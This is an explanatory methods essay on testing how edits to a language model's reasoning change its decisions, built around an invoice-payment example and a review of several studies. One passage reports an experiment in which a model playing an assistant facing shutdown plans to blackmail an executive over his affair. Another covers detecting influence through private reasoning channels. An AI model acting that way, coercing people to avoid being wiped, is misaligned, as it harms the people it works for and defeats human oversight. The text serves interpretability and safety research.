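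Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, relate the problem of wording one meaning in many ways to a known problem in epidemiology. Causal claims about a treatment usually assume that all versions of it have the same outcome, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. Text edits break this assumption because every edit is a compound treatment, which combines the meaning under test with a particular choice of words. Replacing one string with another has a definite effect, but it is unclear how much of that effect is due to the meaning. One remedy they cite is to write the same meaning in several ways and check whether the result is stable. For the invoice, that could mean writing ten different sentences expressing doubt and reporting the payment rate for each.

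### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

A tester who needs a sentence expressing doubt can write one, borrow one from another transcript, or run the model from the point of the alteration until it produces one. Macar and colleagues call an alteration on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text, given what comes before it, and off-policy otherwise. A sentence the same model wrote in a different context counts as off-policy, since it may not fit the new context.

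They compared these sources in two scenarios where a model may threaten to expose private information. In the blackmail scenario, adapted from Lynch and colleagues (2025), the model plays Alex, an assistant at a consulting firm. Alex reads company emails and learns that the new technology chief, Kyle Johnson, is about to wipe Alex and is having an affair. The other scenario concerns whistleblowing.

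The researchers edited the model's reasoning by inserting sentences that might discourage such behaviour. Each sentence expressed an alternative, a consequence, doubt, an ethical concern, a pause, or a question about the current approach. Some were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model's reasoning in other runs. For the on-policy version, they generated candidate sentences by running the model from the insertion point, then kept those whose embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for sentences with similar meanings) were close to the intended meaning. They inserted the sentences at the five positions in each chain of reasoning where resampling had changed the outcome most. Randomly chosen positions gave a similar pattern.

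The off-policy sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The researchers also classified the model's immediate response to each insertion as ignoring the sentence, acknowledging it but keeping to the plan, or changing the plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: acknowledged | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
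|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of resampled ones. Most of the difference came from sentences that the model acknowledged without changing its plan. The share that changed its plan rose only from 64.7% to 67.4%, so these local scores barely reflect the much larger difference in blackmail rates. The scores covered just 128 characters, about twenty words, on either side of the insertion. A changed plan was also not necessarily a better one. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", the model moved from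 thinking about Kyle's passcode to thinking about how to use his affair against him.

### Is it the source or the content?

In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues attribute the weak effect of off-policy text to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites an out-of-place step as if it were "not me" or "not relevant".

These are different explanations, and there is some evidence against the idea that models recognise text as foreign. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the reasoning chains they gave to four open models. Without a warning that a chain might have been altered, the models identified the altered chains at chance. With the warning, they did only modestly better, even when the researchers had replaced the whole chain with one from another model. They were no better at spotting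 changes to their own reasoning than to other models' reasoning.

The models noticed irrelevance more easily. When told that someone had inserted a step, they found an irrelevant one between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one set of questions, compared with low single digits for a paraphrased or missing step. In a variant of the detection test, the inserted step was on topic but did not follow from the text before it, and accuracy fell well below chance. This suggests that the models were detecting irrelevance rather than recognising that they hadn't written the step. However, a model could still respond differently to text it didn't write without being able to report it.

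If relevance is what counts, the resampled sentences may have worked better because of their content. Selecting by meaning could also have introduced other differences. It can't have picked out runs that were already more hesitant, because all four kinds of sentence are inserted at the same place in the same reasoning. A resampled sentence also can't bring a hidden state of doubt with it, since the model is stateless. Any other difference must be in the words themselves.

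The examples that Macar and colleagues publish suggest that there were such differences. One handwritten insertion, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", follows the fact that only Kyle can start the wipe. Nothing about that fact is uncertain, and the model ignores the insertion. A resampled insertion, "However, that's speculative", follows a guess that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, where it fits. The embedding filter was also loose. Under "consequences", the handwritten example is a question about the potential consequences of an action, while the resampled one is a question about whether an email needs a response. Under "pause", the list includes "Wait, let me think about this more carefully" and "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess". Judging by the order of the list, the second is the resampled one, and it is a concrete proposal to make to someone else.

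A few examples can't show how much of the effect came from such differences. Macar and colleagues also tried off-policy edits written by an agent that could see the model's token probabilities as it wrote. These edits still had less effect than resampled ones, and the researchers take this to mean that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw probability. But a highly probable sentence can still be vague, so we would also expect this result if the sentences' content explained the difference in effect.

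A better check would be to reword each resampled sentence by hand, which keeps its content but changes its source. If the effect remains, the content caused it. Alternatively, people who don't know where the sentences came from could rate how specifically each one responds to the text before it, and the tester could compare sentences with similar ratings.

The advantage of resampled text also depends on the task. When Macar and colleagues repeated the comparison on mathematics problems, the model ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences and 9.2% of handwritten ones. The average effect score was slightly higher for the resampled sentences, though (3.84 against 3.49 out of 5). They suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

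In the invoice example, a handwritten sentence is the right way to test how the assistant responds when someone else puts text into its reasoning, but a poor way to test the effect of the assistant's own doubts. If the sentence has little effect, that is weak evidence that those doubts don't affect its decision. Resampling approximates the model's own weights in the formula above, provided that the filter accepts every sentence of doubt and nothing else. It requires many samples when the model rarely expresses doubt.

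### An answer that contradicts the reasoning before it

In our example, the assistant answers the verification question immediately. Suppose it had reasoned first and written "The certificate is current and the bank details match, so the supplier is verified" before answering "yes". If the tester changed the answer to "no", the new answer would contradict the sentence before it.

The tester can leave the break in place. Everything before the answer is then unchanged, so any change in the payment rate must come from the "no". The derivation above still applies, and the result shows what would happen in the rare runs where the model wrote "no" there by chance. But the model may treat the "no" as a slip and correct it in the next sentence, in which case the payment rate mostly reflects how the assistant handles slips. Reading a sample of the continuations will show how often this happens.

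The tester can also delete the earlier reasoning and rerun the model from the question until its reasoning leads to a "no". If that happens in 2% of runs, it will take 50 attempts on average. The resulting transcript is coherent and on-policy. But this is backtracking, and the objections in the new reasoning could themselves stop the payment. As with the log of past invoices, the tester is observing a "no" instead of setting one. The comparison also needs a fresh set of runs that ended in "yes", since the original run may not be typical of them.

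Another edit helps separate the effect of the objections from that of the answer. The tester takes a transcript in which fresh reasoning led to "no", changes only the answer to "yes", and regenerates the rest. If the assistant still refuses to pay, the objections were probably enough to cause the refusal without the "no". The edited transcript also has a break, so it's worth checking for corrections here too.

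The tester can sometimes avoid the choice. If the tester samples the earlier reasoning many times, some samples will be undecided, with the model giving "yes" a probability of perhaps 0.6 and "no" 0.4. The tester can follow one of these samples with either answer without contradicting it, and the preceding text is identical in both versions. I would start with these samples if the model produces enough of them. However, the result describes only cases in which the assistant was undecided, and the assistant may rely on its answer more in those cases than when the file is clear.

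### Control edits

Even a careful alteration may change the decision only because it changed the text. Yang and colleagues took 919 medical questions in which the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis and swapped every gendered word. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When another model instead paraphrased one sentence in each original question, changing about as many tokens as the swap had, the answer changed on 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so without the paraphrase test, the first result could have been mistaken for evidence of gender bias.

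A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed its answer on 7.4% of questions after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), so gender seemed to matter a little, but far less than the 7.4% alone would suggest.

The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the alteration does. On a set of 100 patient descriptions, Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens that the paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%. The share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether they needed a visit. For a gender swap that altered a single token, the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

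Rerunning the unaltered prompt is a useful control for sampling noise, but it isn't enough, because rewording alone can also change the answers. Yang and colleagues tested four alterations to patient descriptions, on three questions and two models. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the alteration changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14 it changed them no more than a paraphrase did.

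A test that finds no effect may be too weak to detect one, so it also needs an alteration that should have a large effect. After swapping the gendered words, Yang and colleagues asked the models whether the patient was male, and the answers flipped in 87% and 96% of cases. They also tried adding one year to the patient's age, which should not affect that answer. On the smaller model, four of their five measures showed no more change than after a paraphrase, and the fifth was borderline.

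Counting flipped answers can miss a real effect, because a paraphrase pushes answers in various directions while the feature under test may push them all the same way. Yang and colleagues gave two models short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. With the larger model, the share of answers that flipped was only 0.7 percentage points higher after swapping the gender than after a paraphrase. But changing a biography from male to female consistently lowered the odds of "professor", by roughly two fifths. They measured this from the model's scores for the two answers, which can change a lot without changing which one is higher.

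Paraphrases can be flawed controls because they may slightly alter the meaning. In a medical description, a small change of wording can make a symptom seem worse or a patient less reliable. The paraphrase then changes more answers than it should, which may hide a real effect of the alteration. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish the alteration from a paraphrase, not as proof that the feature has no effect.

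For the invoice, a tester could replace "yes" with "correct" as a paraphrase, and change a digit in the invoice's reference number as an irrelevant edit. The tester could also add a line to the prompt in which the supplier withdraws the invoice, as an alteration that should certainly matter. Suppose the payment rate is 0.80 after "yes", 0.76 after "correct" and 0.28 after "no". The wording then has very little effect, and the tester can attribute most of the fall from 0.80 to 0.28 to the meaning of the answer. If the rate had been 0.35 after "correct", the fall to 0.28 would be almost no evidence of whether the supplier's verification affects the assistant's decision.

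## Keeping the later reasoning fixed

Once the tester has altered an answer, the simplest option is to leave the later reasoning unchanged. The model then produces only the decision, once with the altered answer in its context and once with the original.

The reasoning in the run under test was favourable. With favourable reasoning, the assistant pays with probability 0.9 after "yes" and 0.7 after "no", so the direct effect of the answer is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.20. With unfavourable reasoning, it would be 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.30. The direct effect therefore depends on the reasoning, and a tester who wants one figure for the assistant has to average over many pieces of reasoning.

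The tester can measure the effect by sampling the decision repeatedly and counting payments, but this is not very precise. With 100 decisions for each version, the estimated difference would usually fall between 0.09 and 0.31. If the software reports token probabilities and a single token such as "pay" or "hold" determines the decision, the tester can read off 0.9 and 0.7 after one pass over each transcript, with no sampling noise.

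The tester can also use token probabilities on a longer text. The tester gives the model the altered input followed by the text it originally wrote, and computes how likely the model would have been to write that text. If the original text becomes much less likely, it depends on the part of the input that the tester changed.

### What the interfaces allow

These methods require that the tester can supply reasoning for the model to continue from and, for scoring, see the model's token probabilities. Commercial interfaces increasingly rule this out for hidden reasoning.

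Anthropic's Claude models return their reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the user sends back with the next message. According to Anthropic, any readable text that comes with it is a summary, never the raw reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the interface checks that everything before the block is unchanged. If the tester has edited an earlier answer, the interface returns an error or, if the tester has chosen this option, removes the block. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check also covers four slightly older models for accounts opened since 31 August 2026. The check is meant to stop outsiders from extracting the reasoning to train other models, but it also prevents a tester from keeping the hidden reasoning after altering the input.

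Prefill, where the user supplies the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues from there, used to be another option. Anthropic now returns an error for prefill on models that don't support it, including Claude 4.6 and later, according to the software company Agno's release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

OpenAI's hosted models have similar limits. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users see only a summary of the reasoning of models such as o3. OpenAI's *Websocket events* lists options to request token probabilities for the final reply, but the reasoning only in encrypted form. In a forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user describes switching the reasoning off because the interface doesn't provide probabilities for it.

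The tester usually needs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, to work with hidden reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss is one such model, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how software can return the model's raw reasoning.

A partial substitute on hosted models is to have the model reason in its visible replies. The tester asks for the verification answer, the reasoning and the decision in three successive messages, then edits the answer, keeps the reasoning and samples the decision again. This works only if the model doesn't also reason privately before deciding. Users can't turn off private reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), so the model may write new private reasoning in response to the edited answer.

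### A private scratchpad and a public statement

Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, scored fixed text to test whether one part of a system was influenced by reasoning it could not read. The system was a 7-billion-parameter language model playing two roles. A proposer, A, reasoned in private and then made a public statement. A verifier, B, read the statement, reasoned in private and replied. A mask, which limits the earlier tokens the model can draw on at each point, kept B from reading A's private reasoning.

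Lorup first tried simpler ways to detect influence. One was to look for short sequences of text shared by A's private reasoning and B's text. This reported 84% leakage even with the mask in place, because both roles were solving the same problem and wrote the same equations. Removing sequences that also appeared in the prompt or the public statements helped only a little. Another was to plant a random string or an absurd claim in the private reasoning and check whether the other role repeated it. It never did, even without the mask, because a model can read nonsense without repeating it.

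The method that worked was to replace A's private reasoning, keep A's public statement and B's text word for word, and see how much less likely B's text became. Let X be A's private reasoning, X′ a replacement from another sample, P the public statement and T the text by B. For a context C, the average negative log-likelihood of T is

ℓ(C, T) = −(1/|T|) × Σ log p(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where |T| is the number of tokens in T and the sum runs over all of them. The shift is

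Δ = ℓ([prompt, X′, P], T) − ℓ([prompt, X, P], T)

A positive Δ means that B's text was more likely after A's real reasoning than after the replacement. For the invoice, with the answer as the altered element and the single token "pay" as the scored text, the same formula gives a shift of −ln 0.7 + ln 0.9, or about 0.25 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| Test | Influence detected without the mask | Influence detected with the mask |
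|---|---|---|
| Shared sequences, corrected | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Planted strings | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shift in likelihood | 54.4% | 13.6% |

The figures in the last row probably use the stricter threshold of 0.05 nats per token that Lorup adopted later. Lorup defines the rate as the share of cases with a positive shift, but the average shifts are so large that it is unlikely only 54.4% were positive. If any positive shift did count, 54.4% would be unimpressive, since random shifts are positive half the time.

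The replacement's length also mattered. If it has more or fewer tokens than the original, all the later text moves to new positions. Models of this type encode position, so the likelihoods can change even when the content of the replacement has no effect. Lorup corrected for this by using only replacements with exactly the same number of tokens. The influence of A on B went from 22.2% to 25.3%, and the influence of B's private reasoning on A's next text fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. Different lengths therefore did not explain A's influence on B. (In the invoice, "yes" and "no" will usually be one token each, but changing "verified" to "not verified" moves everything after it.)

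A larger run covered three saved versions of the model and 13,734 comparisons. At the 0.05 threshold, A influenced B in 23.6% to 39.3% of cases, and B influenced A in 2.3% to 7.0%. The figures for B's influence on A come from a less natural setup, because in 82% to 95% of those comparisons the conversation had ended after one exchange and Lorup added a fixed bridging text to make A speak again.

### The same words in a different state

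B could not read A's private reasoning, and A's public words were the same in both versions, so the influence must have come through those words.

For each token, a model computes lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer, from that token and the ones before it. The activations for A's public statement can therefore reflect A's private reasoning. When the model then writes B's text, it uses those activations, which still carry traces of the reasoning. Replacing the private reasoning changes the activations for the public statement, even though its words stay the same.

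Lorup checked this by scoring everything again with the connections from the private reasoning to the public statement blocked. The shift was exactly zero in all 13,734 cases. Lorup acknowledges that this result is partly built in, because the mask had already closed the other routes. It is still a useful check that the mask works as intended and nothing else in the software was leaking information.

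In the invoice test, the model recomputes the activations of every word in the kept paragraph after the tester changes "yes" to "no". When it decides, the model can then draw on the "no" itself or on the paragraph, whose activations the "no" has changed. The direct effect of 0.20 includes both influences, and is direct only in the sense that neither involves a change of wording in the paragraph.

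A tester with access to the model's internals can separate them. Suppose the tester keeps the "no" but gives the paragraph the activations it had after "yes", and the payment probability is 0.85. The model's direct use of the "no" then accounts for 0.05 of the 0.20, and the other 0.15 comes from how it processes the paragraph after reading a "no".

### A suggestion the models rarely mention

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) used fixed text to study an influence that seldom appears in models' text. They gave people's accounts of difficult moral situations to two small open-weight models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and asked whether each account's author was in the wrong. Half of the prompts also contained the line "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

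The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. But a keyword search of 500 responses from each model found only 4 by Gemma and 113 by DeepSeek that acknowledged the suggestion, though it may have missed some.

Comparing ordinary responses with and without the suggestion would not have helped much, because any two sampled responses differ anyway. Im and colleagues instead took one response at a time and ran it through the model under both prompts. At every position the response so far was identical, so any difference in the probabilities for the next token came from the suggestion. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

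KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

where *p* and *q* are the two sets of probabilities and the sum runs over the likely next tokens *v*. It is zero when the two sets match.

The researchers trained an edit module to find out where in the text the suggestion was acting. The module is a small network that adds a correction to each token's activations about halfway through the model's layers. The corrections are meant to make a model that has read one prompt predict the response as if it had read the other. The researchers scored the module by how much of the original divergence it removed, which was 47.8% on DeepSeek. A module trained to reproduce the other prompt's activations instead of its probabilities removed only 20.4% on DeepSeek and made the match worse on Gemma. Activations that look close to the right ones can evidently still lead to the wrong predictions.

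The corrections that mattered most were often at the words of the question, which came after the suggestion in the prompt, and at filler tokens such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation. The module might have found a route that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also tested the original model without the module. They replaced the activations at the question and filler tokens with those from the other version. This removed 16.2% of the divergence for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, well above what replacing the same number of random tokens did. More than four fifths of the effect remains unexplained.

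The activations at a line break carried part of the suggestion's influence, even though a line break is the same character with or without the suggestion and has no meaning a reader could inspect. In one case, removing that influence made Gemma more likely to write that it would "determine" whether the author was in the wrong, and less likely to write "choose".

This comparison shows what the suggestion does at each point in a given text, but not what the model would have written from start to finish. The original prompt also partly shaped the wording of the kept text. Macar and colleagues found that a hint the model never mentioned still had a subtle, cumulative influence on its reasoning, and that this influence persisted after they removed the hint. A test that keeps the reasoning fixed doesn't count this influence as part of the direct effect.

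### When the kept paragraph repeats the old answer

The assistant's original paragraph begins "Since the supplier is verified", which contradicts a "no", so the figure of 0.7 may no longer apply. That figure describes payment after a "no" and favourable reasoning, but the assistant will rarely claim that the supplier is verified when it writes favourable reasoning after a "no".

The assistant might resolve the contradiction by following the paragraph and pay 88% of the time, in which case the answer would appear to have almost no direct effect. It might instead treat the contradiction as a warning sign and pay 30% of the time, which would make the answer appear very important. Either result would be weak evidence about ordinary runs, in which the answer and the reasoning usually agree.

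Likelihood scores have the same problem. Suppose the kept paragraph has 40 tokens, and changing the answer to "no" lowers the probability of the word "verified" from 0.8 to 0.02 but affects nothing else. The shift for that word is ln 40, or about 3.7 nats, which averages 0.09 nats per token over the paragraph. That is above Lorup's threshold, even though it shows only that the model tends not to contradict itself. A tester should therefore look at the shift for each token as well as the average. Lorup's replacements came from other samples and often would not have fitted the public statement that followed, so the mismatch may account for part of the measured influence.

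### When the test changes what it measures

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Schrödinger's CoT* using addition problems, which have a definite answer. They had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers, using 256 chains of reasoning in a standard format. For 111 + 435, part of the chain reads "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model then wrote 641, which follows from the altered number, or the original 541.

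The model followed the altered number in only 21.1% of cases, but this result depended heavily on what else the text contained. Taken alone, it suggests that the model usually gets the next number without using the one it has just written.

| Altered text | Followed the alteration |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100.0% |

With both copies changed, the chain contains the false statement that 111 + 400 = 611, and the model still followed it every time. Its behavior depended on whether the two copies agreed. Similarly, changing only the last mention of the sum never affected the final answer, but changing the last two mentions did in 99.2% of cases.

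Kang and colleagues then looked at attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. They recorded the weights from 20 other, unaltered sums and forced the model to use them on the altered chains. With these weights, the model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time. With weights from 20 *altered* sums, it followed the number 14.7% of the time, so freezing the weights does not alone explain the increase. The alteration seems to make the model draw less on the altered number. In an ordinary run, the model probably relies on that number more than the simple test suggests.

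We can't take 73.3% as the true figure, though, because forcing the weights is also an intervention. At a later step, where the final sum first appears in the chain, forcing either set of weights made the model follow the alteration less often than changing the text alone did. The researchers suspect that forcing the weights damages some of the model's mechanisms at that step. The experiment shows that altering the text can change how a model uses it, but not how much the model relies on unaltered text.

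The task was also unusually favourable to this effect, because a model that can add three-digit numbers without writing out the steps can always go back to the original numbers in the prompt. Most of the evidence comes from one model, and the effect was weaker at most other steps. But the assistant has a similar fallback, since the supplier's file is still in its prompt when it reads the altered answer. If changing the answer makes little difference, the assistant may be relying on the file or on the old answer in the kept paragraph, and either could matter less in an ordinary run.

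### Removing the contradiction

Rewriting the paragraph to agree with the "no", for instance by beginning it "Although the supplier is not verified", makes the transcript consistent, but it states the altered answer twice, like changing both copies of 511. This can show the overall effect of verification on the assistant's decision, but not the direct effect, because part of the change now comes from the rewritten reasoning. The result also depends on the wording, since "although" plays down the problem and "because" would not.

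A better approach is to cut the opening clause in both versions, leaving "The amount matches the purchase order, so there is no reason to hold this invoice" beneath the "yes" and the "no". The reasoning is then identical and no longer includes the claim that the supplier is verified. Because this is not exactly what the model wrote, the tester should also compare the payment rates after "yes" with and without the clause. If both are close to 0.9, the cut probably had little effect. The remaining text may still conflict somewhat with the "no", because "no reason to hold this invoice" is an odd thing to write about an unverified supplier.

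The tester can also look for reasoning that needs no editing. Among many favourable paragraphs, some may discuss only the amount and the purchase order. These are the model's own words and fit either answer reasonably well. But they may come from cases where verification had little influence on the assistant's decision, in which case the measured effect will be too small.

If almost every paragraph mentions verification, it helps to run the test in both directions. The tester first puts a paragraph from a "yes" run beneath a "no", then puts a favourable paragraph from a "no" run beneath a "yes". In the second test, the contradiction is in the "yes" version. An assistant that follows the paragraph will show little effect in either test. An assistant that refuses to pay whenever it finds a contradiction will show a large effect in the first test and a small or reversed one in the second. If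 payment drops by a similar amount from "yes" to "no" in both tests, such as 0.20, the contradiction is unlikely to be the main cause.

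## Letting the model write the later reasoning again

The tester can let the model write a new paragraph, which avoids the contradictions caused by keeping the old one. For the invoice, this takes four steps.

1. Cut the transcript just after the verification answer, and discard the reasoning and the decision.
2. Make two copies, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no".
3. Have the model continue each copy many times, with the same settings, until it decides whether to pay.
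4. Subtract the payment rate after "no" from the payment rate after "yes".

For this assistant, the total effect of the answer is 0.80 − 0.28 = 0.52. This is much larger than the direct effect of 0.20 with favourable reasoning, because the assistant usually writes unfavourable reasoning after a "no".

The "yes" copy also needs new continuations, because comparing with only the original run, which ended in payment, would give 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

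Regeneration is also easier to do on hosted models, where the interface prevents testers from keeping the hidden reasoning. The tester edits a finished reply and doesn't need the hidden reasoning that followed it.

### How many runs to make

Suppose that 100 continuations of each copy produce 80 payments after "yes" and 28 after "no". The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.28 × 0.72 / 100) = √0.003616 ≈ 0.060

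The 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.060 ≈ 0.12 on either side, from 0.40 to 0.64, which is enough to show that the answer matters a lot. Halving the width would take four times as many runs.

If the software reports token probabilities, the tester can record the probability of "pay" at the end of each continuation instead of drawing a decision. This removes the noise from the final draw but not from the reasoning. After "yes", the recorded value is 0.9 in four fifths of runs and 0.4 in the rest, so its variance is 0.04, compared with 0.16 for drawn decisions. After "no", the variance falls from about 0.20 to 0.08.

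| Continuations of each copy | 95% interval, counting payments | 95% interval, recording probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ± 0.24 | ± 0.13 |
| 100 | ± 0.12 | ± 0.07 |
| 400 | ± 0.06 | ± 0.03 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.04 | ± 0.02 |

Control edits need more runs because their effects are small. If the true payment rate is 0.80 after "yes" and 0.76 after "correct", 100 runs of each give an interval of about ± 0.11 around the difference of 0.04. Narrowing that to ± 0.02 by counting payments would take about 3,300 runs of each.

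These intervals all concern a single invoice. To make a claim about the assistant in general, the tester needs many invoices, and a few runs on each will usually be more informative than a thousand runs on one.

### From planted mistakes to resampled sentences

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this test. A 175-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Another model then rewrote one sentence of the reasoning so that it contained a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the altered sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

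The final answer changed roughly 52% of the time on algebra problems but only 7% of the time on easy science questions, averaged over different positions for the mistake. The model got 96% of those science questions right with or without reasoning, so the reasoning it wrote was mostly unnecessary.

Lanham and colleagues compared the answer from each altered run with the answer from the original run. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, so some answers would have changed even if the model had continued from the correct sentence, and their figures include this noise. The test can also miss cases where the answer does depend on the reasoning, because a model that notices the mistake and corrects it will reach the same answer as before.

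Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that change the outcome. They took one response by GPT-3.5 to each of 30 questions on each of seven tasks. At every position in the response, they listed up to ten tokens that the model might have drawn there with a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 continuations from each. For a yes-or-no outcome, their two main quantities are

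o(t, w) = the probability of the outcome when token w is at position t

o(t) = Σ p(w | earlier text) × o(t, w)

where the sum runs over the possible tokens *w*. A sudden change in o(t) from one position to the next suggests that the token drawn there mattered.

They found at least one such change in 63% of responses on a task of joining the last letters of four names, in 43% on general exam questions, and in none on questions about coin flips. One question required identifying an actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model drew "Mia" as the start of the name, after which the continuations settled on Mia Sara. In an arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis.

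A search for sudden changes can miss an important token if the model was very likely to draw it. Suppose the assistant answers "yes" with probability 0.9, and the probability of payment is 0.80 after a "yes" and 0.28 after a "no". Just before the answer, the probability of payment is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.748. A "yes" therefore raises it by only 0.052, even though it ends up 0.52 higher than it would after a "no". Bigelow and colleagues therefore also compared the alternative tokens directly. They estimated the chance that a response would reach its end without the decoder drawing an alternative that greatly changed the outcome. On average, this chance was between 0.13 and 0.33, depending on the task.

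A step in a chain of reasoning is usually a sentence or more. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, scored sentences in 20 chains by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, with one correct and one incorrect chain for each of ten difficult mathematics problems. They generated 100 continuations with each sentence in place, and 100 from just before it, where the model wrote some other sentence. Their measure is

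importance(Sᵢ) = KL( p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) )

Here Sᵢ is the original sentence, Tᵢ is its replacement, and A and A′ are the final answers with the original and the replacement. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ keeps only replacements that differ in meaning from the original, which the researchers judged by comparing embeddings.

The invoice example shows why that condition is needed. If a tester regenerates from just before the answer, nine in ten runs will contain another "yes", and the overall payment rate will be 0.748, close to the 0.80 that follows a "yes". Keeping only the runs with a "no" gives a rate of 0.28. The importance of the "yes" is then 0.28 × ln(0.28/0.80) + 0.72 × ln(0.72/0.20), or about 0.63 nats. This number doesn't show whether the "yes" made payment more or less likely. An estimate from samples will also almost always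 be above zero, even for a sentence that has no effect. For a decision with two outcomes, the difference in rates, 0.80 − 0.28 = 0.52, is easier to interpret.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty had more importance than sentences that retrieved a fact or did a calculation. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, had ranked calculations highest. For example, the two methods give different results on the problem of how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts towards 20, counting four digits for each 6, but the first 6 is only 110 in binary, so the answer is 19. Its thirteenth sentence starts converting the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reach 19 rises sharply. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't show the sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

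Scoring every sentence also produces false alarms. The chains averaged 144 sentences, and in a chain of that length, about seven would appear significant at the 95% level by chance even if none of them mattered. A tester who picks the highest-scoring sentences should therefore measure them again with new continuations.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, replaced a reasoning step with an incompatible one and had the model write the rest again. A step scored highly if this repeatedly turned a correct final answer into a wrong one. The average score rose from 0.41 to 0.88 after they pruned the chains, which they interpret as evidence that the original chains contained many unnecessary steps. However, removing low-scoring steps is bound to raise the average, and they tested only ten questions. A high score also doesn't prove that the original step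 was necessary, because a false statement can mislead a model that didn't need that step.

### When the later text comes from other sources

So far, the model has written everything after the alteration. Suppose instead that the assistant can query a bank's database, email the supplier, and send the case to a second model that checks for fraud. The later text then includes the database result, the supplier's reply and the second model's message. If the tester changes "yes" to "no" but keeps an old reply from the supplier, the test no longer measures the total effect, because part of the later text is still fixed.

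Some of what follows the alteration can stay the same. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Pearl's equations to state the rule that a variable keeps its original value if no causal path leads to it from the altered one. The day's exchange rate therefore stays the same, as does an unrelated email that arrived that afternoon. The supplier's reply to the assistant's email has to be new, because the assistant may write a different email after a "no", or none at all.

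When a tool command changes, the tester should run the new command and use its real output. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) warns that inserting an invented output, even a plausible one, changes what the agent observes as well as what it does, so the test measures something else.

A person's replies are harder to regenerate than the model's reasoning. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of the model's replies in a finished conversation and replays the user's later messages as recorded. This needs no simulated user, but it leaves out any effect the changed reply would have had through those messages. For example, a manager who wrote "Good, go ahead" after the assistant's "yes" would probably not have written it after a "no".

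An agent's actions also change things outside the transcript. Suppose the assistant added the supplier to a list of approved accounts after answering "yes". If the tester changes the answer in the text but leaves the supplier on the list, the assistant may still pay because of the list, and the test will underestimate the effect of the answer. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) therefore says that measuring a total effect requires starting from before the event or changing both the text and the state of the environment.

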